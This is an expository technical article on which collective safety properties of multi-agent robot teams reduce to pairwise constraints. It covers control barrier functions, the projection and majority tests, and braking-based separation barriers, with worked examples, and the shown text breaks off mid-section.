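# Which collective safety properties can be written as conjunctions of pairwise constraints

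## Agents, safe sets and the arity of a constraint

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles, computer programs or other agents that act in a shared environment. A collective safety property is a requirement that the group must meet at every moment. Some of these properties can be written as a list of conditions on pairs of agents, but others depend on three or more agents together and cannot be reduced to such a list. Much of the work on keeping robot teams safe starts from pairs, so a property that does not split into pairs needs either another method or a stricter substitute that does split.

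In this field, "safety" means only that nothing bad ever happens. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace this meaning to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. The requirement that something good eventually happens is called liveness. A robot that never moves may therefore be safe even if it never completes its task.

Consider ten robots in a warehouse under four requirements:

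- Any two robots stay at least 0.5 m apart.
- At most three robots are in any one aisle.
- The robots at the chargers together draw at most 10 kW.
- The radio network stays connected. Two robots have a direct link if they are within 15 m of each other, and every robot can reach every other, if necessary by relay.

The first requirement is a list of 45 conditions, one for each pair of robots. The other three cannot be written this way. Four robots in one aisle break the rule, but any two of them could stand in the same places if the other two were elsewhere, so a rule about pairs would have to either allow all four or forbid a harmless arrangement of two. Similarly, ten robots drawing 1.1 kW each exceed the power limit, although 2.2 kW is an ordinary load for two. Two robots 25 m apart are in radio contact if a third stands halfway between them, but not if the team has split into two clusters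 25 m apart, so their own positions do not determine whether they are in contact.

### Definitions

The state x_i of agent i is what we need to know about the agent at one moment, such as its position, velocity, battery charge or power draw. A configuration is the list of all n states, x = (x_1, ..., x_n). A predicate is a condition that is either true or false for a configuration, and the safe set is the set of configurations for which the safety predicate is true. A conjunction joins predicates with "and", so it is true when all of its parts are true.

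The arity of a safety property is the smallest number k such that the property is a conjunction of constraints on at most k agents each. In symbols, k is the smallest number for which

S = {x : P_A(x_A) is true for every group A of at most k agents},

where S is the safe set, x_A stands for the states of the agents in A, and each P_A is a predicate on those states alone. The predicates may differ from group to group, so a forklift may need a wider berth than a small cart. No arity exceeds n, because the whole property is itself a constraint on all n agents.

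Minimum separation has arity two. The aisle rule has arity four because it forbids any four robots from sharing an aisle but allows any three to do so. The power limit has arity ten in this team. Any nine of the robots in the example draw a total of 9.9 kW, which is acceptable if the tenth draws nothing, so even a complete list of conditions on groups of nine would not rule out the violation. Such arguments apply the projection test, which compares an unsafe configuration with what each smaller group does in safe ones.

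Arity is a property of the safe set, not of how the constraint is worded. "The smallest distance between any two robots in the team is at least 0.5 m" refers to the whole team, but it has arity two because it describes the same set as the 45 separate pairwise conditions.

The arity of a constraint is the number of agents it involves, however many numbers describe each agent. For example, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) uses a constraint on the positions and velocities of two robots, which holds if the two can still brake in time to avoid a collision. In the plane, this constraint involves eight numbers, but it is pairwise because they describe two agents.

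Surveys of the field often use a coarser distinction. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, call a property local if one can check it from individual agents' states, as with obstacle avoidance or a speed limit, and global if it requires the joint state. These local properties have arity one. Global properties include both collision avoidance and connectivity, which differ greatly in arity, so one cannot tell from the label whether a pairwise method will work.

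### Control barrier functions

Arity concerns how one can describe a safe set. Keeping a moving system inside that set is a separate problem, and control barrier functions are a common tool for it. The standard model is

x' = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x' is the rate of change of the configuration, u is the control input (motor commands, for instance), f(x) is how the system moves when the input is zero, and g(x) gives the effect of the input. The designer then picks a differentiable function h so that the safe set is where h(x) ≥ 0 and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. In this framework, safety means that the safe set is forward invariant, which means that the system never leaves the set once it is inside.

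The mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the basic condition in the 1940s. A system without inputs stays in the set exactly when h' ≥ 0 at every boundary point, provided that the gradient of h is not zero there. This condition is correct but awkward for a controller, because it applies only once the system reaches the boundary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* that control laws built on the boundary alone are discontinuous and may chatter (switch rapidly back and forth). Earlier authors instead required h' ≥ 0 everywhere, which would prevent a robot from ever moving closer to a wall.

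The condition that Ames and colleagues adopted lies between the two:

h' ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does, and at h = 0 it is zero. To see why this is enough, take α(h) = ah with a positive constant a. Then h can fall no faster than an exponential decay, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at), which stays above zero for ever if it starts there. If a disturbance pushes the system outside, h is negative, −α(h) is positive, and the condition forces h to rise again.

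A function h is a control barrier function if, at every configuration in the region of interest, some available input satisfies the condition. The 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues gives the theorem that, with the same proviso about the gradient, any Lipschitz continuous controller that respects the condition makes the safe set forward invariant. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some Lipschitz continuous controller keeps the system inside it, then h satisfies the condition on the set for some α. The method therefore loses no generality for such sets, but the designer still has to find a set that the available inputs can make invariant, and this may be smaller than the set originally specified.

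The safety filter puts the condition to work. Suppose that some other controller, designed for the task, proposes an input u_nom. The filter applies the input u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to h'(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

For a fixed x, the rate h' is a constant plus a linear term in u, so the constraints are linear. Since the objective is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. When the planned input already meets the constraint, the filter does not change it.

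For example, a robot moves along a straight rail with an end stop at 10 m. Its position is x and the controller sets its speed directly, so x' = u, with time in seconds. If h = 10 − x and α(h) = 0.5h, then h' = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5(10 − x). The task controller's target speed is 2 m/s throughout.

| Position (m) | h (m) | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Speed after the filter (m/s) |
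|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The filter does nothing until the robot reaches 6 m. After that, the remaining distance is 4e^(−0.5t) m, which is 54 cm after four seconds and under 3 cm after ten. In the last row, the robot has overshot the mark and the filter moves it back.

Two robots now share the rail, with robot 2 ahead of robot 1, and must stay at least 0.5 m apart. The barrier is h_12 = x_2 − x_1 − 0.5, and the condition becomes u_1 − u_2 ≤ 0.5h_12, which caps their closing speed. When they are 2.5 m apart, the cap is 1 m/s. If robot 1 plans to advance at 1.5 m/s while robot 2 reverses towards it at 0.5 m/s, they would close at 2 m/s. The smallest correction slows each robot by 0.5 m/s, so robot 1 advances at 1 m/s and robot 2 stands still.

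This constraint involves only the states and inputs of robots 1 and 2. Likewise, a barrier on k agents gives a constraint on the states and inputs of only those k agents, as long as each agent's motion depends only on its own state and input. If the agents influence one another physically, for example by carrying a load together, h' can also depend on other agents' states, and a pairwise safe set may then require a control constraint on more than two agents.

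For a whole team, Wang and colleagues write one such constraint for each pair of robots and call the collection "safety barrier certificates". A single quadratic program then finds the smallest total change to the robots' inputs that satisfies every constraint and every robot's acceleration limit. The verification literature had already used "barrier certificate" to mean a function that proves that a system without inputs avoids an unsafe set.

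### Combining barriers with "and" and "or"

A property with several parts needs several barriers, which can be combined into one using minimums and maximums. The minimum expresses "and", because min(h_1, h_2) ≥ 0 exactly when both h_1 and h_2 are nonnegative. The maximum expresses "or", because max(h_1, h_2) ≥ 0 exactly when at least one of them is nonnegative. In *Boolean Composability of Constraints and Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems*, Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt add −h for "not" and build the requirements of a robot team from these operations. For example, the barrier for collision avoidance is the minimum of the barriers for all pairs of robots.

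The minimum of several barrier functions may not be differentiable where two of them are equal. Suppose three robots are on the rail, with the outer two at 0 m and 4 m and the middle one at x_2. The two barriers are x_2 − 0.5 and 3.5 − x_2. Their minimum, h, has slope 1 when x_2 is below 2 m and slope −1 when it is above. At 2 m, h' is undefined, and so is the barrier condition as stated.

The easiest way to handle "and" is to give the quadratic program each constraint separately instead of their minimum. This works if some input satisfies all of them. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025) stress in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* that this needs checking, because there may be states, called conflicts, where each barrier admits a safe input but no input satisfies every barrier. Actuator limits can also leave the program without a solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for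 Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which the program for a linear system still has one.

This remedy fails for "or", because imposing both constraints would turn the "or" into an "and". Glotfelter and colleagues keep the minimum or maximum and require the barrier inequality to hold for the gradient of every term within a small margin of the active one. Near a tie, the controller therefore respects both terms, whichever is momentarily smaller. Other researchers replace the corner with a smooth curve, which slightly changes the safe set. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots*, start from functions that are positive inside the safe set and zero outside it, so that a product expresses "and" and a sum expresses "or". They also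 warn that a combination of valid barriers need not be a valid barrier. In discrete time the corners cause no problem, as *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) notes, because the condition compares successive values of h and needs no derivative.

Joining constraints with "or" can produce a constraint with a higher arity than any of its parts, but joining them with "and" cannot. In Glotfelter and colleagues' experiment with five robots, each of three followers had to stay within a set distance of at least one of two leaders. Every distance in this rule is between two robots, but this part of the specification has arity three. A follower may be far from either leader if it is near the other, so no condition on a single pair can rule out a follower that is far from both.

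Constraints on single agents can combine into a constraint on the whole group. Ong and colleagues treat requirements of the form "at least r of these p constraints hold", for which the combined barrier is the r-th largest of the p values. The aisle rule fits this form. If h_k is nonnegative when robot k is outside the aisle, "at most three inside" becomes "at least seven of the ten h_k are nonnegative". Written out with "and" and "or", that allows 176 combinations of robots outside, but the method needs only ten inequalities, one for each robot. It sorts the values and uses the seventh largest as a pivot. With three robots inside, the pivot belongs to the outside robot nearest the entrance, and its inequality stops that robot at the entrance, while those already inside may go deeper. The controller still has to know where all ten robots are in order to sort the values, and whether a suitable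 input always exists is a separate question.

### High order does not mean high arity

Control theorists also speak of "high-order" barrier functions, where "order" refers to time derivatives, not the number of agents. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, define the relative degree of a barrier as the number of times it must be differentiated before the control input appears. In their example, a car must keep a minimum gap behind another car that drives at constant speed, and the driver controls acceleration. The first derivative of the gap is the difference of the two speeds, which does not contain acceleration, but the second derivative does, so the relative degree is two.

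In such a case the ordinary condition h' ≥ −α(h) gives the filter nothing to adjust. Xiao and Belta treat ψ = h' + α(h) as a second barrier and limit how fast it can fall. If the input on the rail is now acceleration and v is the robot's speed, then ψ = −v + 0.5(10 − x). The condition ψ ≥ 0 is the speed cap from the table, now a condition on the state. The guarantee covers only states in which both h and ψ are nonnegative. A robot at 8 m moving at 2 m/s has not hit anything, but it is above the cap of 1 m/s, so the theorem does not apply to it.

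Relative degree and arity vary independently. The robot that accelerates towards the end stop has a barrier of relative degree two and arity one. Two robots with direct speed control have a separation barrier of relative degree one and arity two. In the charging example, the barrier "10 kW minus the total" has arity ten, and its relative degree is one if the controller sets the rate at which each robot's power changes.

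## How to tell whether a property splits into pairwise constraints

To show that a property is a conjunction of pairwise constraints, it is enough to list pairwise constraints that together describe it. Showing that no such list exists is harder, because the constraints could use any predicates. The projection test avoids this problem by constructing the strictest list of pairwise constraints that allows every safe configuration. If that list also allows an unsafe configuration, no list of pairwise constraints describes the property.

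### The projection test

Take a team of n agents with safe set S. For a group A of k agents, the projection S_A is the set of joint states that these agents take in at least one safe configuration. The join of the projections is

J_k(S) = {x : x_A is in S_A for every group A of k agents}.

A configuration x is in the join if, for every group of k agents, some safe configuration gives those agents the same states as x. The safe configuration may differ from group to group. Every safe configuration is in the join because it matches itself, but the join can also contain unsafe ones.

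The test is exact: S is a conjunction of constraints on at most k agents if and only if S = J_k(S).

If S = J_k(S), the predicates "x_A is in S_A" are the constraints we need. For the other direction, suppose that S is the conjunction of some predicates P_A, and let x be any configuration in J_k(S). For each group A, there is a safe configuration y that agrees with x on A. Since y is safe, P_A(y_A) is true, and P_A(x_A) is the same statement, so it is true too. This holds for every group, so x satisfies all the predicates and is safe. The join therefore contains nothing outside S. (A predicate on fewer than k agents counts as a predicate on k agents that ignores some of them.)

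The proof does not depend on what the states are, so the test works for positions and velocities as well as for on/off switches. Montanari (1974), in *Networks of Constraints*, proved the case k = 2 for finite sets of states. He also showed that no list of pairwise constraints describes a set strictly between S and J_2(S), so J_2(S) is the tightest pairwise approximation of S from outside. An outer approximation lets some unsafe configurations through, so a designer who wants to replace a safety property with pairwise constraints needs an inner approximation.

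Kimura, Makino and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the integer points in 2-decomposable polyhedra by closedness under operations*, call a set "2-decomposable" if it equals the join of its pair projections. The proof above shows that every set defined by constraints on two variables each is 2-decomposable, which contradicts their remark in the introduction that such a set need not be.

A property can split into pairwise constraints even when it can't be written as linear inequalities with two variables each. Kimura and colleagues give the example of the safe set {(0,0,0), (1,1,2), (2,1,2), (1,2,2)}, where each agent's state is a whole number. This set equals the join of its pair projections, but any two-variable linear inequality that holds at all four points also holds at (1,1,1). This is because the pair (1,1) occurs in the safe set for agents 1 and 2, and for the other two pairs of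 agents it lies midway between (0,0) and (2,2), which both occur. A predicate that lists the allowed pairs does exclude (1,1,1), since agents 1 and 3 are never both in state 1 in a safe configuration.

Projections can also be stricter than the designer's pairwise rule. Suppose three robots share a rail 1 m long and must stay at least 0.5 m apart. Robots 1 and 2 satisfy the rule at 0.2 m and 0.8 m, but this leaves no room for robot 3, because three robots fit only at 0, 0.5 and 1 m. The projection therefore excludes that pair of positions. The test must compare each pair with safe configurations of the whole team, not just with the rule for two.

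### Witnesses

When the test fails, the join contains an unsafe configuration. This one configuration, called a witness, is enough to prove that the arity exceeds k.

The standard small example is even parity. Three agents each have a switch that is on (1) or off (0), and a configuration is safe if an even number of switches are on. The safe set is {000, 110, 101, 011}. The configuration 111 is unsafe, but every pair of agents in it matches a safe configuration:

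| Pair of agents | Their states in 111 | Safe configuration with the same states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | on, on | 110 |
| 1 and 3 | on, on | 101 |
| 2 and 3 | on, on | 011 |

The unsafe configuration 111 passes every pair check that the safe configurations pass, so even parity of three bits has arity three. Each pair of agents takes all four combinations of on and off across the safe configurations, so any pairwise constraint that allows every safe configuration also allows every unsafe one. With n agents, even parity has arity n, because any n − 1 of them can take any combination of on and off and the last one can always correct the parity.

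Most possible properties have no pairwise form, as the textbook chapter *Constraint Networks* points out. Ten on/off agents have 1,024 configurations and therefore 2^1024 possible safe sets. Each pair of agents has four joint states and therefore 16 possible predicates, so the 45 pairs allow at most 16^45 = 2^180 combinations of predicates. But most of the 2^1024 safe sets are arbitrary collections that nobody would want to enforce, so the count does not show how often useful properties are pairwise.

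A witness is easy to check because, for pairs in a team of ten, it consists of one unsafe configuration and at most 45 safe ones to compare it with. Finding a witness or proving that none exists can take much longer. *Constraint Networks* notes that deciding whether a relation has a pairwise form is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Pairwise data and pairwise conditions

A property can be computable from data about pairs without being a conjunction of conditions on pairs. Suppose a warehouse lets robots pass within 2 m of each other, but only one pair at a time. A list of the distances between pairs is enough to check this rule. If robots 1 and 2 are close together, and robots 3 and 4 are close together at the other end of the building, the rule is broken. But any three of these robots include only one close pair, and their positions would be allowed if the fourth were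 elsewhere. Conditions on groups of three therefore can't rule out this arrangement, so the arity is more than three. It is exactly four, because two close pairs involve at most four robots, so conditions on groups of four catch every violation.

A property splits into pairwise constraints if each pair of agents can be given its own yes-or-no condition so that the property holds exactly when every pair meets its condition. This is much stricter than being computable from pairwise data, which is true of any property of the agents' states because the states of all pairs together include the state of every agent. Connectivity, for example, can be computed from the list of direct links but does not split into pairwise constraints. A limit on a sum of pairwise terms, such as the total interference among a set of radios, generally does not split either, because many small contributions can together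 exceed the limit.

### Rules for teams of any size

The projection test applies to one team of fixed size. Many safety rules are meant for any number of agents. For these, we want to know whether the rule has the form "every group of at most k agents satisfies φ", with the same predicate φ regardless of team size.

A property is hereditary if it stays true when any agents are removed. A minimal violation is an unsafe group that becomes safe when any one of its agents is removed. A property can be written as a conjunction of constraints on at most k agents each if and only if it is hereditary and every minimal violation has at most k agents, with k = 2 for pairwise constraints.

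Suppose first that the rule has this form. Removing agents from a safe group leaves only small groups that already satisfied φ, so the rule is hereditary. Now take a minimal violation M. Some group B of at most k agents in M fails φ, so B is unsafe by itself. If B were smaller than M, removing an agent outside B would leave an unsafe group, contradicting the minimality of M. So B is all of M, and M has at most k agents.

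For the converse, let φ mean "this group is safe". If a group is safe, then by heredity every smaller group within it satisfies φ. If a group is unsafe, we can remove agents one at a time for as long as the remaining group stays unsafe. This leaves a minimal violation, which has at most k agents and fails φ.

Minimum separation passes with k = 2, because any group that breaks it contains two robots that are too close, and those two break it by themselves. If a lift may carry at most two robots, the minimal violations are three robots in the lift, so k = 3. Connectivity shows why heredity is needed. Any disconnected team contains two robots with no direct link, so all minimal violations of connectivity are pairs. But a third robot can connect such a pair by relay, as in the warehouse, and requiring a direct link between every two robots would forbid that team.

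For a particular team of n agents, a rule with this form has arity at most k, since the same constraints apply. The arity can be lower if the team has no spare room. Suppose a building has two aisles and each may hold at most two robots. The minimal violations have three robots, but a team of five has no safe configuration, so a single constraint that is never true describes its empty safe set.

This cannot happen if every agent has an idle state, such as being outside the aisle or drawing no power, that never makes a safe group unsafe. If m agents form a minimal violation and the rest of the team is idle, the whole configuration is unsafe. Any choice of m − 1 agents omits at least one member of the violation. Making every omitted member idle makes the configuration safe without changing the states of the chosen m − 1 agents. The original configuration is therefore a witness against arity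 m − 1. With idle states, the arity equals the size of the largest minimal violation the team can form.

The case k = 2 corresponds to flag complexes in topology. A simplicial complex is a collection of finite sets that contains every subset of its members. It is a flag complex if it contains every finite set of points whose pairs all belong to it. Let the points be the combinations of an agent and a state that are safe for that agent alone. The safe groups of a hereditary property form a simplicial complex, and the minimal violations are the groups outside it whose proper subsets all belong to it. A hereditary property is therefore pairwise exactly when its complex is a flag complex.

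In that case, a single graph describes the whole rule. Its edges connect points that are safe together, and a group is safe when every two of its points share an edge. Under the lift rule, any two robots may ride together but three may not, so three robots that want to use the lift form a triangle with all three edges but no interior. A flag complex would have to include the interior, so the lift rule can't be described by such a graph.

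### The majority test

The tests so far compare unsafe configurations with safe ones, but an on/off property can also be tested using only safe ones. Any three safe configurations determine a new one, in which each agent has the state it has in at least two of the three. The property has a pairwise form exactly when this new configuration is safe for every choice of three.

For example, suppose at most two of three machines may be on. The configurations 110, 101 and 011 are safe, but each machine is on in two of them, so taking the majority state of each machine gives 111. That is unsafe, so the rule is not pairwise. If at most one machine may be on, any three safe configurations contain at most three "on" states in total. The majority result could have two machines on only if there were at least four, so it is always safe and the rule is pairwise.

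For agents with more than two states, all three states may be different, and we need a rule for that case. A majority operation is any function f of three states for which

f(x, x, y) = f(x, y, x) = f(y, x, x) = x.

A majority operation f takes three states and returns the repeated state whenever at least two of them match. If all three differ, it can return any state. A safe set is closed under f if applying f agent by agent to any three safe configurations always gives a safe one. A theorem in Jeavons, Cohen and Cooper (1998), *Constraints, Consistency and Closure*, implies that any set closed under a majority operation is a conjunction of pairwise constraints. Bodirsky and Mamino (2018) note in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Median-Closed Semilinear Constraints* that the result also holds when agents have infinitely many possible states.

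To see why, take three agents and a configuration x that passes every pair check. Then there are three safe configurations, which agree with x on agents 1 and 2, on agents 1 and 3, and on agents 2 and 3, respectively. Each agent has its state from x in at least two of them, so the majority operation gives back x. Since the safe set is closed under this operation, x is safe. For a larger team, suppose x matches a safe configuration on every group of three agents. Then for any group of four, we can take three safe configurations that each match x on the group except possibly at one agent, with a different exception for each. The majority operation combines them into a safe configuration that matches x on all four. Repeating this step for larger groups eventually covers the whole team. The proof also works if the operation differs from agent to agent.

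The converse also holds for on/off states, which have only one majority operation. Suppose the safe set is pairwise, and let z be the majority result of three safe configurations. At each of any two agents, at most one of the three configurations differs from z. At least one configuration therefore agrees with z at both agents, so every pair in z occurs in a safe configuration, and z is safe by the projection test. Given an explicit list of m safe configurations, the majority test takes at most m³ majority calculations, so the NP-hardness of the general problem does not affect it.

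### Why the majority test is only sufficient for continuous states

For numbers, the natural majority operation is the median, the middle of the three values. Unlike the majority test for switches, the median test can fail for a pairwise property. Suppose two robots on a line must stay at least 1 m apart, in either order. This rule is pairwise because it involves only two robots. The configurations (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) are safe, but taking the median of each robot's positions gives (0.5, 1), where the gap is only 0.5 m.

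Bodirsky and Mamino characterise the safe sets that pass the median test when each agent's state is one number and the safe set is defined by linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The safe set must be a conjunction of pairwise conditions, each of which has a particular shape when one agent's state is plotted against the other's. For every unsafe point in this plot, the horizontal line through it, the vertical line through it, or one of the four quadrants between these lines must be entirely unsafe.

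Separation in either order fails this condition. The unsafe points form a strip along the diagonal, and there are safe points in every quadrant around (0, 0) and along both lines through it. If robot 2 always stays ahead of robot 1, as when neither can pass the other on a rail, the rule becomes x_2 − x_1 ≥ 1. Moving robot 1 forward or robot 2 back from an unsafe position then only reduces x_2 − x_1, so one whole quadrant around that position is unsafe and the rule meets the condition.

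No other majority operation would make the two-way rule work. Suppose majority operations f_1 and f_2 for the two robots preserve a separation of 1 m on a 20 m rail, and let v = f_1(0, 10, 20). In the same three configurations, suppose robot 2 is at a, a and b, where a is at least 1 m from both 0 and 10, and b is at least 1 m from 20. All three configurations are safe and f_2 returns a, so v must be at least 1 m from a. This must hold for every such a, so v can only be 0 or 10. By the same argument, v must be 0 or 20 when robot 2 is at a, b and a, and 10 or 20 when it is at b, a and a. No position satisfies all three requirements.

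The reason for the mismatch is that closure under a majority operation guarantees more than pairwise form. It also guarantees that the property stays pairwise if we ignore some of the agents and keep only the projection onto the others. Minimum separation does not always have this feature. Suppose that four robots must stay at least 1 m apart on a 5 m rail, and consider what this requires of robots 1, 2 and 3 alone: they must keep their distance and leave room for robot 4. If they stand at 0.9, 2.5 and 4.1 m, there is no room. Any two of them, however, could be in the same places in a safe configuration of four:

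| Two robots keep their places | The other two could stand at |
|---|---|
| 0.9 m and 2.5 m | 3.5 m and 4.5 m |
| 0.9 m and 4.1 m | 1.9 m and 2.9 m |
| 2.5 m and 4.1 m | 0.5 m and 1.5 m |

The positions 0.9, 2.5 and 4.1 m are therefore a witness, so the condition on three robots is not pairwise, although it comes from a pairwise condition on four. Montanari gave a finite example of this effect in 1974. Kimura and colleagues use a similar one to show that no condition of the form "closed under these operations" can capture pairwise form exactly. Their safe set {(0,0,1,2), (0,1,0,3), (1,0,0,4)} is pairwise, and the fourth number in each state identifies the one switch that is on. Without the fourth number, the rule is "exactly one of three switches is on", and 000 is a witness against it. A set closed under an operation always stays closed when a coordinate is removed, but a pairwise set can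 stop being pairwise, so the two properties cannot be equivalent. The example also shows that adding a variable can lower the arity.

Kimura and colleagues obtain an exact characterisation using partial operations, which are defined only for some inputs. The characterisation requires infinitely many of these operations, and they reproduce the projection test because each combines safe configurations that agree with a candidate on different pairs. For continuous states, a successful majority test therefore proves that a property is pairwise, but after a failed test we still have to look for a witness.

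### Testing for larger groups

The majority test extends from pairs to groups of k agents. A near-unanimity operation takes k + 1 states and returns x whenever at least k of them equal x. Majority is the case k = 2. If a safe set is closed under such an operation, it is a conjunction of constraints that each involve at most k agents. The proof is the same as before, except that it uses k + 1 safe configurations instead of three. Each configuration may differ from the candidate at one agent.

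This result goes back to a 1975 paper by Baker and Pixley. According to *Ivo G. Rosenberg's Work on Maximal Clones and Minimal Clones* (2024), they also showed that these operations correspond to a version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which a system of congruences has a solution whenever every k of them have a common solution.

For on/off agents, a suitable operation is a threshold that returns "on" if at least k of its k + 1 inputs are on. For example, k = 3 works for the rule that at most two machines may be on, in a team of any size. Four safe configurations contain at most eight "on" states. A machine is on in the result only if it is on in at least three of the four configurations, so at most two machines can be on and the result is safe. The rule is a conjunction of constraints on three machines, and its arity is exactly three because the majority test has already ruled out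 pairs.

The theorem also helps when the safe set is known only from examples. *Efficient enumeration of solutions produced by closure operations* (2017) considers the smallest set that contains m given on/off configurations of n agents and is closed under the threshold operation. It shows how to test whether a new configuration belongs to this set by checking groups of k agents, in time proportional to m·n^k. If the real safe set is not closed under the threshold operation, this test may accept an unsafe configuration.

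Dalmau, Kozik and colleagues (2016), in *Robust algorithms with polynomial loss for near-unanimity CSPs*, state that the converse of the theorem holds "in some sense". *Sensitive instances of the Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2020) gives the precise version, which is that a near-unanimity operation exists for a family of sets exactly when k-agent projections determine every set in the family. The converse can fail for a single property, even with on/off agents when k is three or more.

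Even parity of three bits is again the counterexample. It involves three agents, so its arity is at most three, but no near-unanimity operation preserves it. Suppose a near-unanimity operation f did preserve it, and let p and q be lists of inputs for agents 1 and 2. Give agent 3 the list p + q, added entry by entry with 1 + 1 = 0. The three entries at each position then form a safe configuration, so applying f to each list must also give a safe configuration, which means that f(p + q) = f(p) + f(q). Near-unanimity requires f to be 0 on any list with a single 1. The list of all 1s is a sum of such lists, so f must be 0 on it too, but near-unanimity requires f to be 1 there.

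## Minimum separation, the standard pairwise property

Minimum separation is pairwise by definition, and several other common requirements have the same form:

- No two robots are in the same doorway at once. This is mutual exclusion, or a cap of one.
- Every two robots stay within 30 m of each other.
- Every two robots transmit on different radio channels.
- Every two robots keep a distance that depends on their types.

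The minimum distance can depend on the types of the two robots. Wang and colleagues simulated a mixed team in which small robots had a safety radius of 0.2 m and large ones 0.4 m. If the safety circles may not overlap, the centres of two small robots must stay at least 0.4 m apart, and those of a small and a large robot at least 0.6 m. When types are fixed, each pair has its own predicate. When a robot's type can change, for instance because it picks up a wide load, the type becomes part of the robot's state and one predicate applies to all pairs.

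A small change of wording can raise the arity. "Every two robots are within 30 m of each other" is pairwise, but "the whole team fits inside a circle 30 m across" is not. Three robots at the corners of an equilateral triangle with 30 m sides satisfy the first rule but break the second, because the smallest circle that contains all three is about 34.6 m across. Helly's theorem, a result about when convex sets share a point, implies that checking every group of three robots is enough in the plane, so the second rule has arity three.

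### Why distance alone is not enough

Suppose first that each robot can set its velocity directly. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, use this model for a laboratory where remote users run their own code on up to 20 small wheeled robots. If p_i is the position of robot i and D_s is the required distance, the barrier for robots i and j is

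h_ij = ‖p_i − p_j‖² − D_s².

With α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant, the barrier condition on the velocities u_i and u_j is

−2(p_i − p_j)·(u_i − u_j) ≤ γh_ij.

The right-hand side is never negative in the safe set, so the team satisfies all of these constraints if every robot stands still. The arena walls add constraints on individual robots, and standing still satisfies those too.

Robots with limited acceleration cannot stop instantly. Two robots 0.6 m apart satisfy a 0.5 m minimum separation, but if they are approaching each other at 3 m/s and each can brake at only 1 m/s², they will violate it whatever they do. The distance also has relative degree two for such robots, so the ordinary barrier condition does not constrain their inputs.

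### The braking barrier

*Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) solves both problems with a barrier that compares the robots' closing speed with their ability to brake. It generalises certificates built for swarms in *Control Barrier Certificates for Safe Swarm Behavior* (Borrmann, Wang and colleagues, 2015).

Let Δp = p_i − p_j be the relative position of the two robots and Δv = v_i − v_j their relative velocity. The closing speed c = −Δp·Δv/‖Δp‖ is the rate at which the distance between them shrinks, so it is positive when they approach. The rest of the relative velocity is perpendicular to the line between the robots and only rotates that line.

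Let a_i and a_j be the largest accelerations that the robots can produce. If both brake fully, the closing speed falls by a_i + a_j every second. It reaches zero after c/(a_i + a_j) seconds, and by then the distance has shrunk by c²/(2(a_i + a_j)). The distance that remains must be at least D_s:

‖Δp‖ − c²/(2(a_i + a_j)) ≥ D_s.

Solving for c gives the highest safe closing speed. The barrier is this speed minus the actual closing speed:

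h_ij = √(2(a_i + a_j)(‖Δp‖ − D_s)) + Δp·Δv/‖Δp‖.

When the robots are moving apart, the second term is positive, so h_ij is positive at any permitted distance.

For example, if two robots can each brake at 1 m/s² and must stay 0.5 m apart, their highest safe closing speed at a distance of 2.5 m is √(2 × 2 × 2), or about 2.83 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 1.41 seconds and uses exactly the 2 m they have to spare.

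Since h_ij contains the velocities, its first derivative contains the accelerations u_i and u_j, which are now the control inputs. Wang and colleagues choose α(h) = γh³. Putting h_ij into the barrier condition and multiplying by ‖Δp‖ gives

−Δp·(u_i − u_j) ≤ b_ij,

where

b_ij = γh_ij³‖Δp‖ + ‖Δv‖² − (Δp·Δv)²/‖Δp‖² + (a_i + a_j)Δp·Δv / √(2(a_i + a_j)(‖Δp‖ − D_s)).

b_ij depends only on the current states and fixed limits of the two robots, so the constraint is linear in the accelerations. The second and third terms together equal the square of the sideways relative speed. This is never negative, so sideways motion can only loosen the constraint.

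For two robots that approach head-on, the constraint caps the rate at which their closing speed may rise:

c' ≤ γ(c_max − c)³ − (a_i + a_j)c/c_max,

where c_max is the highest safe closing speed at the current distance. With γ = 1, the two robots in the example face these caps at 2.5 m:

| Closing speed (m/s) | h_ij (m/s) | Cap on the rise in closing speed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.83 | 5.41 |
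| 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 2.0 | 0.83 | −0.85 |
| 2.5 | 0.33 | −1.73 |
| 2.83 | 0 | −2.00 |

The robots can change their closing speed by at most 2 m/s², so the constraint has no effect at 1 m/s. At 2 m/s they must brake by a combined 0.85 m/s², and at the limit they must brake fully, which they can do. A single pair that starts in the safe set therefore always has an input that keeps it there, but with three or more robots it may be impossible to satisfy every pair's constraint at once.

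### Dividing each constraint between two robots

A central computer that solves one quadratic program for the whole team can split the braking in any way. At 2 m/s, for instance, one robot could brake at 0.85 m/s² while the other coasts. Robots that compute their own inputs cannot arrange this without communicating, so Wang and colleagues divide b_ij in advance, in proportion to braking ability:

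−Δp·u_i ≤ b_ij a_i/(a_i + a_j) for robot i,

Δp·u_j ≤ b_ij a_j/(a_i + a_j) for robot j.

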